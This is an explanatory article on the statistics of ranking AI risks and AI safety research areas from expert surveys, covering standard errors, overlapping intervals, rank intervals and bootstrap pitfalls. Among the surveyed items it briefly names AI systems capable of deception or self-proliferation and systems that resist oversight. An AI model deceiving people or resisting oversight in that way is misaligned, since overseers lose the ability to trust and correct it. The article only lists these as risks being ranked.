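# How reliably AI risks and safety interventions can be ranked when estimates overlap

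## Which AI risks and interventions have been ranked, and how?

Since about 2023, researchers have run a series of expert surveys that rank the risks of artificial intelligence, or ways of reducing them, by priority. Some surveys rank risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or the concentration of power in a few companies. Others rank interventions, meaning research programmes, technical safeguards and public policies that aim to make such harms rarer or milder. The procedure is much the same each time. The organisers list the items, ask specialists to score them, average the scores and publish a league table that runs from the highest average score to the lowest.

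Rankings of AI risks and interventions help governments and foundations with limited money and attention decide which harms to address first and which research to fund. The two broadest surveys rank risks and research areas separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ranked 24 AI risks by severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked technical research areas by how much a modest grant might achieve in them, and they urge funders and policymakers to use the scores. But the scores come from panels of limited size, in some cases three people, and neighbouring items often differ by less than the chance error in their scores, so statistical analysis is needed to determine how much of each ranking the data support.

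### Estimates, errors and ranks

Suppose a town has three old bridges and asks 25 engineers to rate each one's need for repair from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent). Mill Bridge averages 3.6, Station Bridge 3.5 and Harbour Bridge 2.4. Each average is an estimate of the average rating the town would get if it could ask every qualified engineer.

A different group of 25 engineers would have produced slightly different averages. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings (roughly, how far a typical rating lies from the average) divided by the square root of the number of raters. If the engineers' ratings of each bridge have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.2 points. Because of the square root, halving the error to 0.1 points would take four times as many engineers, or 100.

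A 95% interval for an average like this one extends about two standard errors to either side, which gives 3.2 to 4.0 for Mill Bridge, 3.1 to 3.9 for Station Bridge and 2.0 to 2.8 for Harbour Bridge. The 95% describes the method. If the town repeated the exercise many times with fresh panels, about 95% of the intervals it built this way would contain the true average. The interval covers only chance error. If every engineer misread the question in the same way, the interval would be just as narrow but in the wrong place.

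A rank is an item's place in a list sorted by score. Mill Bridge ranks first, Station Bridge second and Harbour Bridge third. The ranking doesn't show that the gap in scores is 0.1 between first and second place but 1.1 between second and third. It also doesn't show how uncertain the scores are. The intervals for Mill Bridge and Station Bridge overlap from 3.2 to 3.9, but the ranking still has to place one bridge above the other.

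A reader can take three different claims from the town's list, and they need increasing amounts of evidence:

- *An item belongs to the leading group.* Mill Bridge is one of the two bridges that most need repair. This survives any reshuffling within the pair. It fails only if Harbour Bridge really belongs above Mill Bridge, and Harbour Bridge sits 1.2 points lower, six times the standard error of either score.
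- *A stands above B.* Mill Bridge needs repair more than Station Bridge does. The evidence for this is a gap of 0.1, half of one standard error, and a second panel could easily reverse it. (Pairs from opposite ends of a list are easy. Neighbours are the hard case, and neighbours are usually what a budget dispute is about.)
- *The whole list is in the right order.* One misplaced pair is enough to make this false, and the number of pairs grows quickly. A list of n items contains n(n−1)/2 of them: 3 for the bridges, 276 for a list of 24 risks, 2,850 for a list of 76 research areas.

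As a rough illustration, a list of 24 items has 23 pairs of neighbours. If each pair had a 90% chance of being in the right order, and these chances were independent, the whole list would have about a 9% chance of being in the right order (0.9²³).

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

A Delphi study surveys experts in rounds, letting them see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of famous names, and the rounds let experts fix answers based on a misread definition. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. According to the project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included financial services practitioners, staff of the Korean and British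 AI safety institutes, professors and national policymakers.

The catalogue came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. The types range from unfair discrimination and fraud to environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw the whole panel's answers and reasons, and could revise their ratings. The researchers repeated this step in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

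Experts declared their fields and rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so nobody rated all 24. The number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency (the difficulty of understanding why an AI system decides as it does). The scores in the table therefore come from knowledgeable people, but partly different groups rated each risk.

For each risk, an expert had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030. In terms of death and injury, the levels are these:

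- negligible: minor injuries at most
- minor: moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths
- substantial: 1 to 99 casualties
- severe: mass casualties, up to a million deaths
- catastrophic: more than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence

Parallel scales cover nine other areas: infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. An outcome counts as a catastrophe if it involves, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. This definition is broad enough to include a wave of computer crime that cost $150 billion and killed nobody.

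Each expert's answer gives two numbers for a risk, an expected severity and a probability of catastrophe. For example, an expert might put 5 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 35 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. With the levels numbered 1 to 5, the expected severity is 0.05×1 + 0.10×2 + 0.30×3 + 0.35×4 + 0.20×5 = 3.55. The probability of catastrophe is 20%, from the points on the top level. Each number is then averaged across experts to give the risk's mean severity and mean probability of catastrophe.

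The experts did this twice, for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The headline table uses business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 [95% interval] | Experts in this field |
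|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned goals or a failure nobody intended. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these two categories overlap in practice. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon, for example, plausibly belongs in both. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only inadvertent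 falsehoods, and the catalogue lists deliberate disinformation separately.

Three of the five risks have the same mean severity to two decimal places, and first and fifth place differ by 0.05 points, so their order in the table carries almost no information. Whether these five form a leading group depends on the gap between the fifth and sixth risks. The table stops at fifth place, so readers have to find that gap in the plots of all the risks.

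The probabilities of catastrophe are further apart and would put the same five risks in a different order. Their intervals come from bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the existing answers, recalculates the average each time and uses the spread of those averages as the margin of error. An interval of 16.9% to 26.4% corresponds to a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the wider interval for weapons and cyberattacks corresponds to about 3.2. All five intervals overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%.

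Some of the study's results don't depend on ranking, because they compare each risk with a fixed probability instead of with other risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual, and gave all 24 at least a 5% probability even with pragmatic mitigations. However, a risk close to the chosen probability can fall above or below it, and Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% level as a reference point for comparison, not an objective threshold.

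The probabilities summarise what the researchers call "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Each 95% interval estimates the average opinion of a larger pool of similar experts, not the chance that the catastrophe will happen. Even a perfectly precise ranking of this kind would therefore only be a ranking of what experts think.

The researchers also did not ask how hard each risk would be to reduce. A severe risk that nobody can do much about may deserve less money than a moderate one with a cheap remedy, so a funder cannot base a spending plan on the severity table alone.

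### The survey of 105 research areas

Tractability makes up half of the score in the survey by O'Brien, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and colleagues. The Delphi study did not cover it. O'Brien's team wanted to find out which technical research would reduce risk most for a given sum. They divided the field into 20 categories and 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area, giving 546 assessments in total, about ten per expert and 5.2 per area.

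Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring significant and measurable progress.

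The threshold for severe harm is lower than the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe by a factor of 10,000 in lives and 10 in dollars, so an area that scores well here is not necessarily the best defence against the risks at the top of the Delphi table.

Areas are ranked by their promise score, which is mean importance multiplied by mean tractability, with a maximum of 25. Multiplication favours areas that do fairly well on both measures over areas that excel on one. "Access control and interface hardening", a branch of computer security, scored 4.75 for importance, which only two areas exceeded. It scored 2.75 for tractability, and the product of 13.06 ranked it 44th. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately, as candidates for larger and longer programmes.

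The ranking excludes 29 areas that received two or fewer ratings on either question, leaving 76. Those 29 include all 24 areas in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety in systems other than language models. Privacy research is missing because too few people rated it, so its absence is not evidence about its merit.

These are the five areas at the top, with the number of raters in brackets:

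| Research area | Promise score | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Oversight of LLM-agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
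| Evaluations for cyber abilities | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as AI models grow. "Evaluations" are tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could help somebody build a chemical weapon, and "LLM-agents" are language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

For four of the five areas, only three or four people answered each question. With so few raters, one person's rating can move an area several places. If one of the three raters of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations had rated importance one point lower, the mean importance rating would have been 4.33 instead of 4.67, the promise score would have been 18.78 instead of 20.22, and the area would have come fifth instead of second.

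O'Brien and colleagues report the number of raters for every area but no standard errors or intervals. They give the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the least, which lets a reader calculate the standard error for those areas. For the oversight of LLM-agents, nine raters and a variance of 0.50 in importance give a standard error of √(0.50/9), or about 0.24 points. The same formula is misleading for the top-ranked area. Its mean of 5.00 on a scale that ends at 5 means that all three raters gave the top mark, so the calculated standard error is zero, even though agreement among three people doesn't make the result certain.

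The shortlist of the 15 "most promising" areas also doesn't follow its stated rule, which requires an average of at least 4 on both questions. Two of the areas have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. The shortlist is actually the top 15 areas by promise score.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that the small sample and uneven coverage limit statistical confidence, and that readers should treat the results as "directional". That is a sensible way to read the list. Tests and monitoring of AI systems are concentrated near the top, the mathematical theory of deep learning is at the bottom, and the scores range from 21.25 to 4.67. A difference that large between broad kinds of work is more informative than the 0.03 points between second and third place. Yet the full table numbers the areas from 1 to 76, which, taken at face value, implies that the order is meaningful throughout the list.

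### Other rankings of interventions

Earlier surveys covered fewer interventions and focused more on policy. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) collected expert opinion on governance practices and served as a model for O'Brien's team. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures against large-scale harms from general-purpose AI. The experts considered a broad range of the measures both effective and technically feasible, which is more useful to a regulator for identifying acceptable options than for choosing a few of them.

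The newest ranking of interventions, from July 2026, covers AI security, which includes protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage and containing AI agents that misbehave. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior specialists and then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored the candidate areas. Seven other experts judged how difficult each area would be to put into practice. The researchers used these inputs to produce two top-ten lists, one ordered by average importance and the other by cost-effectiveness, a composite of importance, the effort required and how far others are already addressing the area.

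A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranks first for importance, and an open library of security tools and guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness. Only the sharing of information about incidents (second for importance, sixth for cost-effectiveness) and a risk management framework for AI agents (tenth and fourth) appear on both lists. The summary tables give ranks without scores or margins of error, so readers cannot tell a clear lead from a near tie, which is a concern with only 14 people scoring.

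Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and that the firm's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-tier security testing came second on cost-effectiveness. This does not prove bias, since the ranking reflects the invited experts' scores, and outside reviewers looked specifically for features of the method that might favour the firm. But if the firm's involvement did bias the results, standard errors would not show it.

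Some experts set priorities without ranking them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sorts research topics into four areas: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. It singles out three priorities as critical after the past year's developments: work on the growing misuse of AI, on the safety of models that anyone can download, and on tests and controls for AI systems that resist oversight. Naming a leading group without scoring or ordering its members is the least demanding claim a priority list can make. O'Brien and colleagues had counted the 2025 edition among the overviews that make no explicit attempt to rank research, and offered their own survey as the remedy.

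## If two estimates overlap, can one still be placed above the other?

One estimate can often be placed above another even when their intervals overlap. Saeri and colleagues give 95% intervals for the probability of catastrophe of 16.9% to 26.4% from dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% from false information. These intervals overlap slightly, but on fairly ordinary assumptions they imply a better than 99% chance that the wider pool of experts would put dangerous capabilities higher.

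The order of two items depends on the gap between their scores. That gap is an estimate with its own standard error, which is smaller than a side-by-side comparison of the two intervals suggests.

### The standard error of a difference

Let s1 and s2 be the standard errors of two scores, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the two scores tend to come out too high, or too low, together. The standard error of the difference is

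√(s1² + s2² − 2ρ·s1·s2)

If different people rated the two items, the errors are usually independent, so ρ is zero and the formula becomes √(s1² + s2²). Suppose the town with the old bridges had sent a separate panel of 25 engineers to each one. Each average would have a standard error of 0.2 points, so the gap between any two bridges would have a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. This is more than 0.2 because both averages can be off, but less than their sum of 0.4 because the errors sometimes go in the same direction and partly cancel.

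Lanzante (2005), in *A Cautionary Note on the Use of Error Bars*, uses a right triangle to show why estimates with overlapping error bars can still differ significantly. The two standard errors are the shorter sides, and the standard error of the difference is the longest side, which is always shorter than the other two combined.

A gap between two estimates is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference. If the two items were truly equal, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, 5% of the time. For independent estimates with standard errors s1 and s2, the standard error of the difference is √(s1² + s2²), which is smaller than s1 + s2. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (s1 + s2), so requiring them to separate is stricter than the 5% test. With equal standard errors, the gap has to be 41% larger than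 the test requires, a factor of √2.

### What overlap can and cannot show

Lanzante's example compares observed data with a climate model. The observations average 3.0 and the model 0.0, each with a standard error of 1.0. Intervals of two standard errors either side run from 1 to 5 and from −2 to 2, so they overlap between 1 and 2. But the difference of 3.0 has a standard error of 1.41, and its interval, 0.18 to 5.82, excludes zero.

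*A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* (Wright, Klein and Wieczorek, 2019) shows this with real data on American commuting times, which averaged 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The 90% intervals overlap between 24.20 and 24.27 minutes. But the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, which excludes zero, so Colorado's average is significantly longer at the 10% level.

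If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, and Wright and colleagues prove that this holds for any correlation between the errors. If they do overlap, the difference may still be significant. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, conclude that the overlap method misses real differences more often than the standard test, and that analysts should use it only when they lack the information for a better method.

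The overlap method is also stricter than most of its users probably realise. With equal, independent errors and large samples, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, which means chance would produce a gap at least this large between equal items about 6 times in 1,000. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rounder figure of 0.01 and adds that the intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval) before the p-value rises to 0.05.

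The overlap method is least misleading when one standard error is much larger than the other, because the standard error of the difference is then close to their sum. But the Delphi study's top five risks have standard errors between 2.3 and 3.2 percentage points, which are close enough to equal that the method is almost as misleading as it can be.

Experienced researchers make this mistake too. Lanzante found 17 articles in about a year of the *Journal of Climate* that used error bars to compare two samples, and only two of them applied a proper test. In about a third of the others, the conclusions would probably have held under a proper test, but in the rest, some would have changed. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a more recent guide for ecologists, still lists "overlap means no significant difference" among the false readings of intervals.

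### Intervals that readers can compare by eye

One remedy is to draw shorter intervals that just touch when the difference between two scores reaches the 5% significance level. If the scores have equal, independent errors, they must differ by 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors of a single score to reach that level. Each interval should therefore extend half that distance, or 1.39 standard errors, on either side of its score. An interval of this length covers the true value about 84% of the time. Maghsoodloo and Huang calculate the exact level as 83.42%, and simulations with skewed data in *Contrasting Diversity Values* also favoured 84% in almost every scenario.

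Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, developed the general version for lists such as school results, which readers want to compare for themselves. Estimates in real lists have unequal standard errors, so no single confidence level is exactly right for every pair. Their method chooses the level that gives the intended error rate on average across all pairs. Wright and colleagues arrive at 77.5% intervals for commuting times in the 50 states and Washington, DC, with a 10% error rate.

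With the same data, the 84% intervals no longer overlap. The interval for dangerous capabilities runs from about 18.1% to 24.9%, and the interval for false information runs from about 9.5% to 16.1%.

These intervals suit a reader comparing one particular pair. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, give the example of parents choosing between two or three local schools. A reader who searches a whole list for pairs whose intervals don't overlap is making many comparisons at once and needs a stricter standard. Even when pairs were considered singly, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimated that about two-thirds of all possible pairs of English schools and colleges could not be told apart on exam results, after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades.

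### The ten pairs in the Delphi study's top five

A test at the 5% level gives a yes or a no, which wastes information. A funder choosing between two risks would rather know how likely it is that the order is right. Under three assumptions, the published intervals are enough to work this out:

- The errors follow a normal distribution. The standard error is then the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92.
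- The errors of different risks are independent.
- Before the survey, every possible size of the true gap was equally plausible. Statisticians call this a flat prior.

The chance that the order is right is then Φ(gap ÷ standard error of the difference), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For dangerous capabilities and power centralization, the gap is 3.5 points and the standard error of the difference is √(2.42² + 3.24²), or 4.05. The ratio is 0.87, so the chance that their order is right is Φ(0.87), or 81%.

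| Pair, higher estimate first | Gap (points) | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors | Chance the order is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 | 3.98 | 0.13 | 55% |
| Power centralization, competitive dynamics | 1.4 | 4.06 | 0.34 | 63% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization | 3.0 | 4.53 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Dangerous capabilities, power centralization | 3.5 | 4.05 | 0.87 | 81% |
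| Weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics | 4.4 | 4.00 | 1.10 | 86% |
| Competitive dynamics, false information | 3.8 | 3.39 | 1.12 | 87% |
| Power centralization, false information | 5.2 | 4.00 | 1.30 | 90% |
| Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics | 4.9 | 3.45 | 1.42 | 92% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, false information | 8.2 | 3.94 | 2.08 | 98% |
| Dangerous capabilities, false information | 8.7 | 3.37 | 2.58 | over 99% |

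Two pairs in the group differ at the 5% level even though their estimates overlap, both involving false information, and several other pairs lean clearly one way. The order of the top two is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. If the true gap between them is half a point, establishing it at the 5% level would take roughly 240 times as many experts on each risk, which means about 20,000 for weapons and cyberattacks alone.

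The probabilities add up to 8.3, so on these assumptions about eight of the ten pairs should be in the right order and about two in the wrong order.

The normal assumption is slightly off, because the interval for false information reaches 5.3 points above the estimate but only 3.9 below it. If the standard errors are instead based on the side of each interval nearer the other estimate, the ratio for dangerous capabilities and false information falls from 2.58 to 2.43, but the chance stays above 99%. The ratio for weapons and false information falls from 2.08 to 2.03, only just above the threshold.

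The flat prior matters more. It makes a true gap of 50 points as plausible in advance as a gap of 2. Someone who expected the risks to lie close together should put less weight on an observed gap. For dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. If that person expected true gaps to be typically about that size, the chance that this pair is in the right order would drop from 92% to 84%.

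We can do a rough version of the calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' ranking of research areas if we assume that all the ratings in the top five varied as much as the importance ratings for oversight of LLM-agents (a variance of 0.50) and that all their errors were independent. The third-placed area would then have about a 57% chance of truly belonging above the fourth, and even the first-placed area would have only about a 74% chance of belonging above the fifth.

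### When the same people rate both items

The independence assumption is the weakest of the three, because some experts rated more than one risk. Suppose the estimated probabilities of catastrophe for two risks are 4 percentage points apart, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √18, or 4.2 points, so the gap is 0.9 standard errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √(9 + 9 − 14.4), or 1.9 points, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors. The chance that the order is right rises from 83% to 98%, although the published intervals are the same in both cases.

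People differ in how they use a scale. One engineer rates every bridge half a point too high, and another rates every bridge too low. If both rate all three bridges, their habits shift every average equally and cancel when one average is subtracted from another. Only their disagreement about which bridge is worse, and by how much, remains. If a separate panel rates each bridge, the panels' habits don't cancel, which adds noise to the difference between the averages.

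Cumming and Finch's earlier paper, also titled *Inference by Eye*, shows how large the effect can be. For two separate groups with similar margins of error, the margin on the difference is about 1.4 times either one. For a single group tested before and after some event, with a correlation of 0.85 between the scores, it is about 0.55 times either one. Readers rarely take this into account. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* reports an exercise in which 473 researchers who had published journal articles adjusted a figure until two means looked just significantly different. The results suggested that many of them did not appreciate that it matters whether the means came from the same people.

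The Delphi study lies between the two designs, since its panels for any two risks overlap in part. If m people rated both risks, n1 and n2 people rated each, and individual answers to the two correlate at r, the correlation between the two averages is

ρ = r·m ÷ √(n1·n2)

Suppose that 50 of the 68 experts on competitive dynamics were also among the 120 on dangerous capabilities, and that their answers correlated at 0.8. Then ρ is 0.44, and the chance that this pair is in the right order is 97% instead of 92%. The overlap of 50 and the correlation of 0.8 are invented, but Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can use the real values. The simplest way is to resample the experts repeatedly, keeping each expert's answers together, and recalculate the gap between the two estimates each time.

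When partly separate panels rate different risks, their ratings can also be biased in a way that standard errors don't measure. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. If cybersecurity specialists worry more about their field than specialists in false information do about theirs, a difference between the panels will look like a difference between the risks. Having one panel rate every item avoids this, but it means asking people about subjects they know less well.

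Even when the same experts judge two risks, the two estimates may not be positively correlated. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Choosing one item leaves fewer places for the others, which lowers the correlation between two items' totals. Of the 272 experts who answered, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors if the two percentages are treated as independent, and having every expert consider both items may not make the estimate of the gap any more precise.

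### How likely the order is to flip

The observed gap between two estimates is the true gap plus an error. The estimates are ranked in the wrong order if the error is in the opposite direction to the true gap and larger than it. For normal errors, the probability of this is Φ(−true gap ÷ standard error of the difference). This probability is 31% for a true gap of half a standard error, 16% for one standard error and 2% for two.

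If the true gap between two items is one standard error, a survey has about a 16% chance of getting their order wrong. Two surveys disagree when exactly one of them gets it wrong, which happens about 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). Two well-run surveys could therefore easily produce opposite orders for items that really differ.

Nobody knows the true gap, however. A reader who has one survey in hand usually wants to know whether a second would agree with it. Two errors now come into play, because the first survey may have misjudged the true gap and the second will have an error of its own. If the second survey is the same size, each contributes one standard error of the difference, and together they make √2. Under a flat prior, the chance that the second survey reverses the order is

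Φ(−observed gap ÷ (√2 × standard error of the difference))

If a gap is just significant at the 5% level, the chance that a second survey of the same size would reverse the order is Φ(−1.96/√2), or about 8%. This is higher than the 2.5% chance that the original order is wrong, because the second survey's order can be wrong even when the first survey's was right. A second survey with four times as many raters would reverse the order about 4% of the time.

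For the Delphi study, the formula gives a 46% chance that dangerous capabilities would switch places with weapons and cyberattacks if new panels of the same size were surveyed. The chance is 16% for a switch with competitive dynamics and 3% for one with false information. Chance error alone should reverse two or three of the ten pairs, even if the new experts answered the same questions under the same conditions.

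## How precisely is an item's place in a whole list known?

Even if the wider pool of experts thought all 24 risks in the Delphi study equally likely to end in catastrophe, testing each of the 276 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 14 significant differences, and a reader looking for clear differences would pick out those pairs. In a list of 76 research areas, the same test would produce about 142 false differences.

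An item's place in a list depends on how it compares with every other item. A risk is fifth of 24 because four others scored higher and 19 scored lower, so any error rate for its place must cover all 23 comparisons together.

A rank interval is the range of places that an item could hold, given the errors in all the scores. A marginal 95% rank interval contains the true place of one item in at least 95% of repetitions. It suits a reader who chose the item before seeing the results, such as a cybersecurity agency that wants to know where AI-assisted attacks rank. Among 24 marginal intervals, however, an average of up to 1.2 will miss the true place. Readers who want to discuss the whole list, or an item they picked because of its rank, need simultaneous 95% rank intervals. These are wider, and they contain the true places of all the items at once in at least 95% of repetitions.

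### From gaps to places

Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm worked out a general way to build both kinds of interval, and Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, turned it into free software. The method needs only the scores, their standard errors and any correlations between them. For a single item, it works like this:

1. Calculate the gap between the item and every other item, and the standard error of each gap.
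2. Find a multiplier to replace the 1.96 of an ordinary test. To do this, simulate the errors thousands of times, with the same standard errors and correlations as the real ones. In each simulation, record the largest gap (in standard errors) that the errors alone produce between the item and any other. The multiplier is the value that this largest gap stays below in 95% of the simulations.
3. Give each observed gap an interval that extends by the multiplier times its standard error on either side. All these intervals are right together about 95% of the time.
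4. Count the items that are surely above, meaning that the whole interval for the gap is on their side of zero. Count the items that are surely below in the same way.
5. Read off the possible places. In a list of n items, with a surely above and b surely below, they run from a + 1 to n − b.

For simultaneous intervals, only the second step changes. The simulation records the largest gap between any two items on the list, which makes the multiplier bigger. A stepwise version narrows the intervals a little by setting aside the pairs it has already separated and recalculating the multiplier for the rest.

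The Bonferroni correction is a cruder method that divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons and gives slightly larger multipliers. For a list of 24, the multiplier is 3.07 for one item's 23 comparisons and 3.74 for all 276 pairs. The Delphi study's top five risks span 8.7 percentage points from first to last, and the gaps between them have standard errors of about 4 points. Two of these risks would have to be about 8 points apart to pass an ordinary test, 12 points apart for marginal rank intervals to separate them, and 15 points apart for simultaneous rank intervals to do so.

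Chetverikov and colleagues apply the method to PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, using the mathematics scores of 37 countries in 2018. The United Kingdom came 13th. Six countries were clearly above it and 14 clearly below, so its marginal rank interval runs from 7th to 23rd. The scores are precise by the standards of expert surveys, with standard errors of two or three points on scores of around 500. But many countries have similar scores, so a difference of a few points can span many places.

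The simultaneous intervals show the same pattern. Germany could be anywhere from 7th to 24th, but Colombia is surely last, and Mexico and Chile each have only two possible places.

The same counts can show which items might belong to a leading group. A country could be in the top five if fewer than five others are clearly above it. Japan, South Korea, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland have the five highest scores, but 12 countries could belong there. Poland, in fifth place, leads Switzerland by 0.3 points, and the standard error of that gap is 3.9. The set of 12 contains all of the true top five with a probability of about 95%, but some of the 12 may have little chance of being in the top five.

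Other methods use the same counting step. Klein, Wright and Wieczorek start from simultaneous intervals for the scores themselves and count the items whose intervals don't overlap. This is easy to do from a published chart, but it is stricter than necessary, for the same reason that checking for overlap is too strict for a single pair. With 24 independent and equally precise scores, it separates two items only if they are about 4.4 standard errors of the difference apart, compared with 3.7 for the Bonferroni version of the direct method. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet work with differences, as Mogstad's team does, but their software assumes independent, normally distributed scores, and independence is doubtful when the same experts rate several items.

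### Why re-ranking resampled data can mislead

Bootstrapping can give each item a rank interval, but it can fail badly when true values are tied or nearly tied. The method resamples the existing answers many times, sorts the list again each time, and takes the middle 95% of the places where an item lands as its interval. Bootstrapping works well for averages, such as those in the Delphi study.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks can be too narrow because every new sample starts from the observed scores, including whatever luck went into them. Suppose that 24 risks are truly equal and equally well measured. One of them comes out on top by chance, typically about two standard errors above the average. Resampling adds fresh noise to that lucky score, so the risk stays near the top in most of the new rankings. Its bootstrap interval runs from 1st to only about 12th or 13th, even though it is truly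 equal to the risk that came last.

Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, describe two earlier fixes. Hall and Miller showed that the ordinary bootstrap fails for ranks and proposed drawing samples smaller than the original. Smaller samples are noisier, so nearly tied items swap places more often, as they should. Xie, Singh and Zhang changed how the items ahead are counted, so that an item barely ahead counts as roughly half instead of one. Their bootstrap remains valid near ties, but it gives an interval for this smoothed rank rather than the actual rank.

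Bootstrap intervals for ranks can be wrong much more often than intended when items are tied. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated rankings of 10 or 30 AI models and built rank intervals that were meant to be right 90% to 98% of the time. When some models were truly tied, the bootstrap intervals were right only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Without ties, both methods were right at least 98% of the time. The standard for being right was strict, because a model tied with three others counted as holding four places and its interval had to contain all four.

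Exact ties between AI risks are unlikely, but a gap that is small compared with its standard error has much the same effect as a tie. The shortcut would therefore work badly for the Delphi study's severity scores, because the highest scores are almost equal.

### Which orders the intervals allow

Rank intervals describe one item at a time. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) uses complete orders instead. An order is compatible with a set of intervals if one value can be picked from each interval so that the values fall in that order.

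Rising's main result is that the compatible orders are exactly the complete orders that keep every non-overlapping pair the right way round. The non-overlapping pairs form a partial order, which ranks some pairs of items and leaves the others open.

If A's interval lies wholly above B's, A must rank above B, because every value in A's interval exceeds every value in B's. Any order that respects all such pairs is possible. To find values that produce it, we can work up from the bottom, giving each item the highest lower limit met so far, including its own, plus a tiny amount to avoid ties. This value fits inside the item's interval. It could exceed the upper limit only if an item ranked lower had an interval wholly above this one, and the order rules that out.

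In the bridge example, Harbour's interval is wholly below those of Mill and Station, which overlap. Two of the six possible orders are consistent with these intervals. Harbour is last in both, and either Mill or Station is first.

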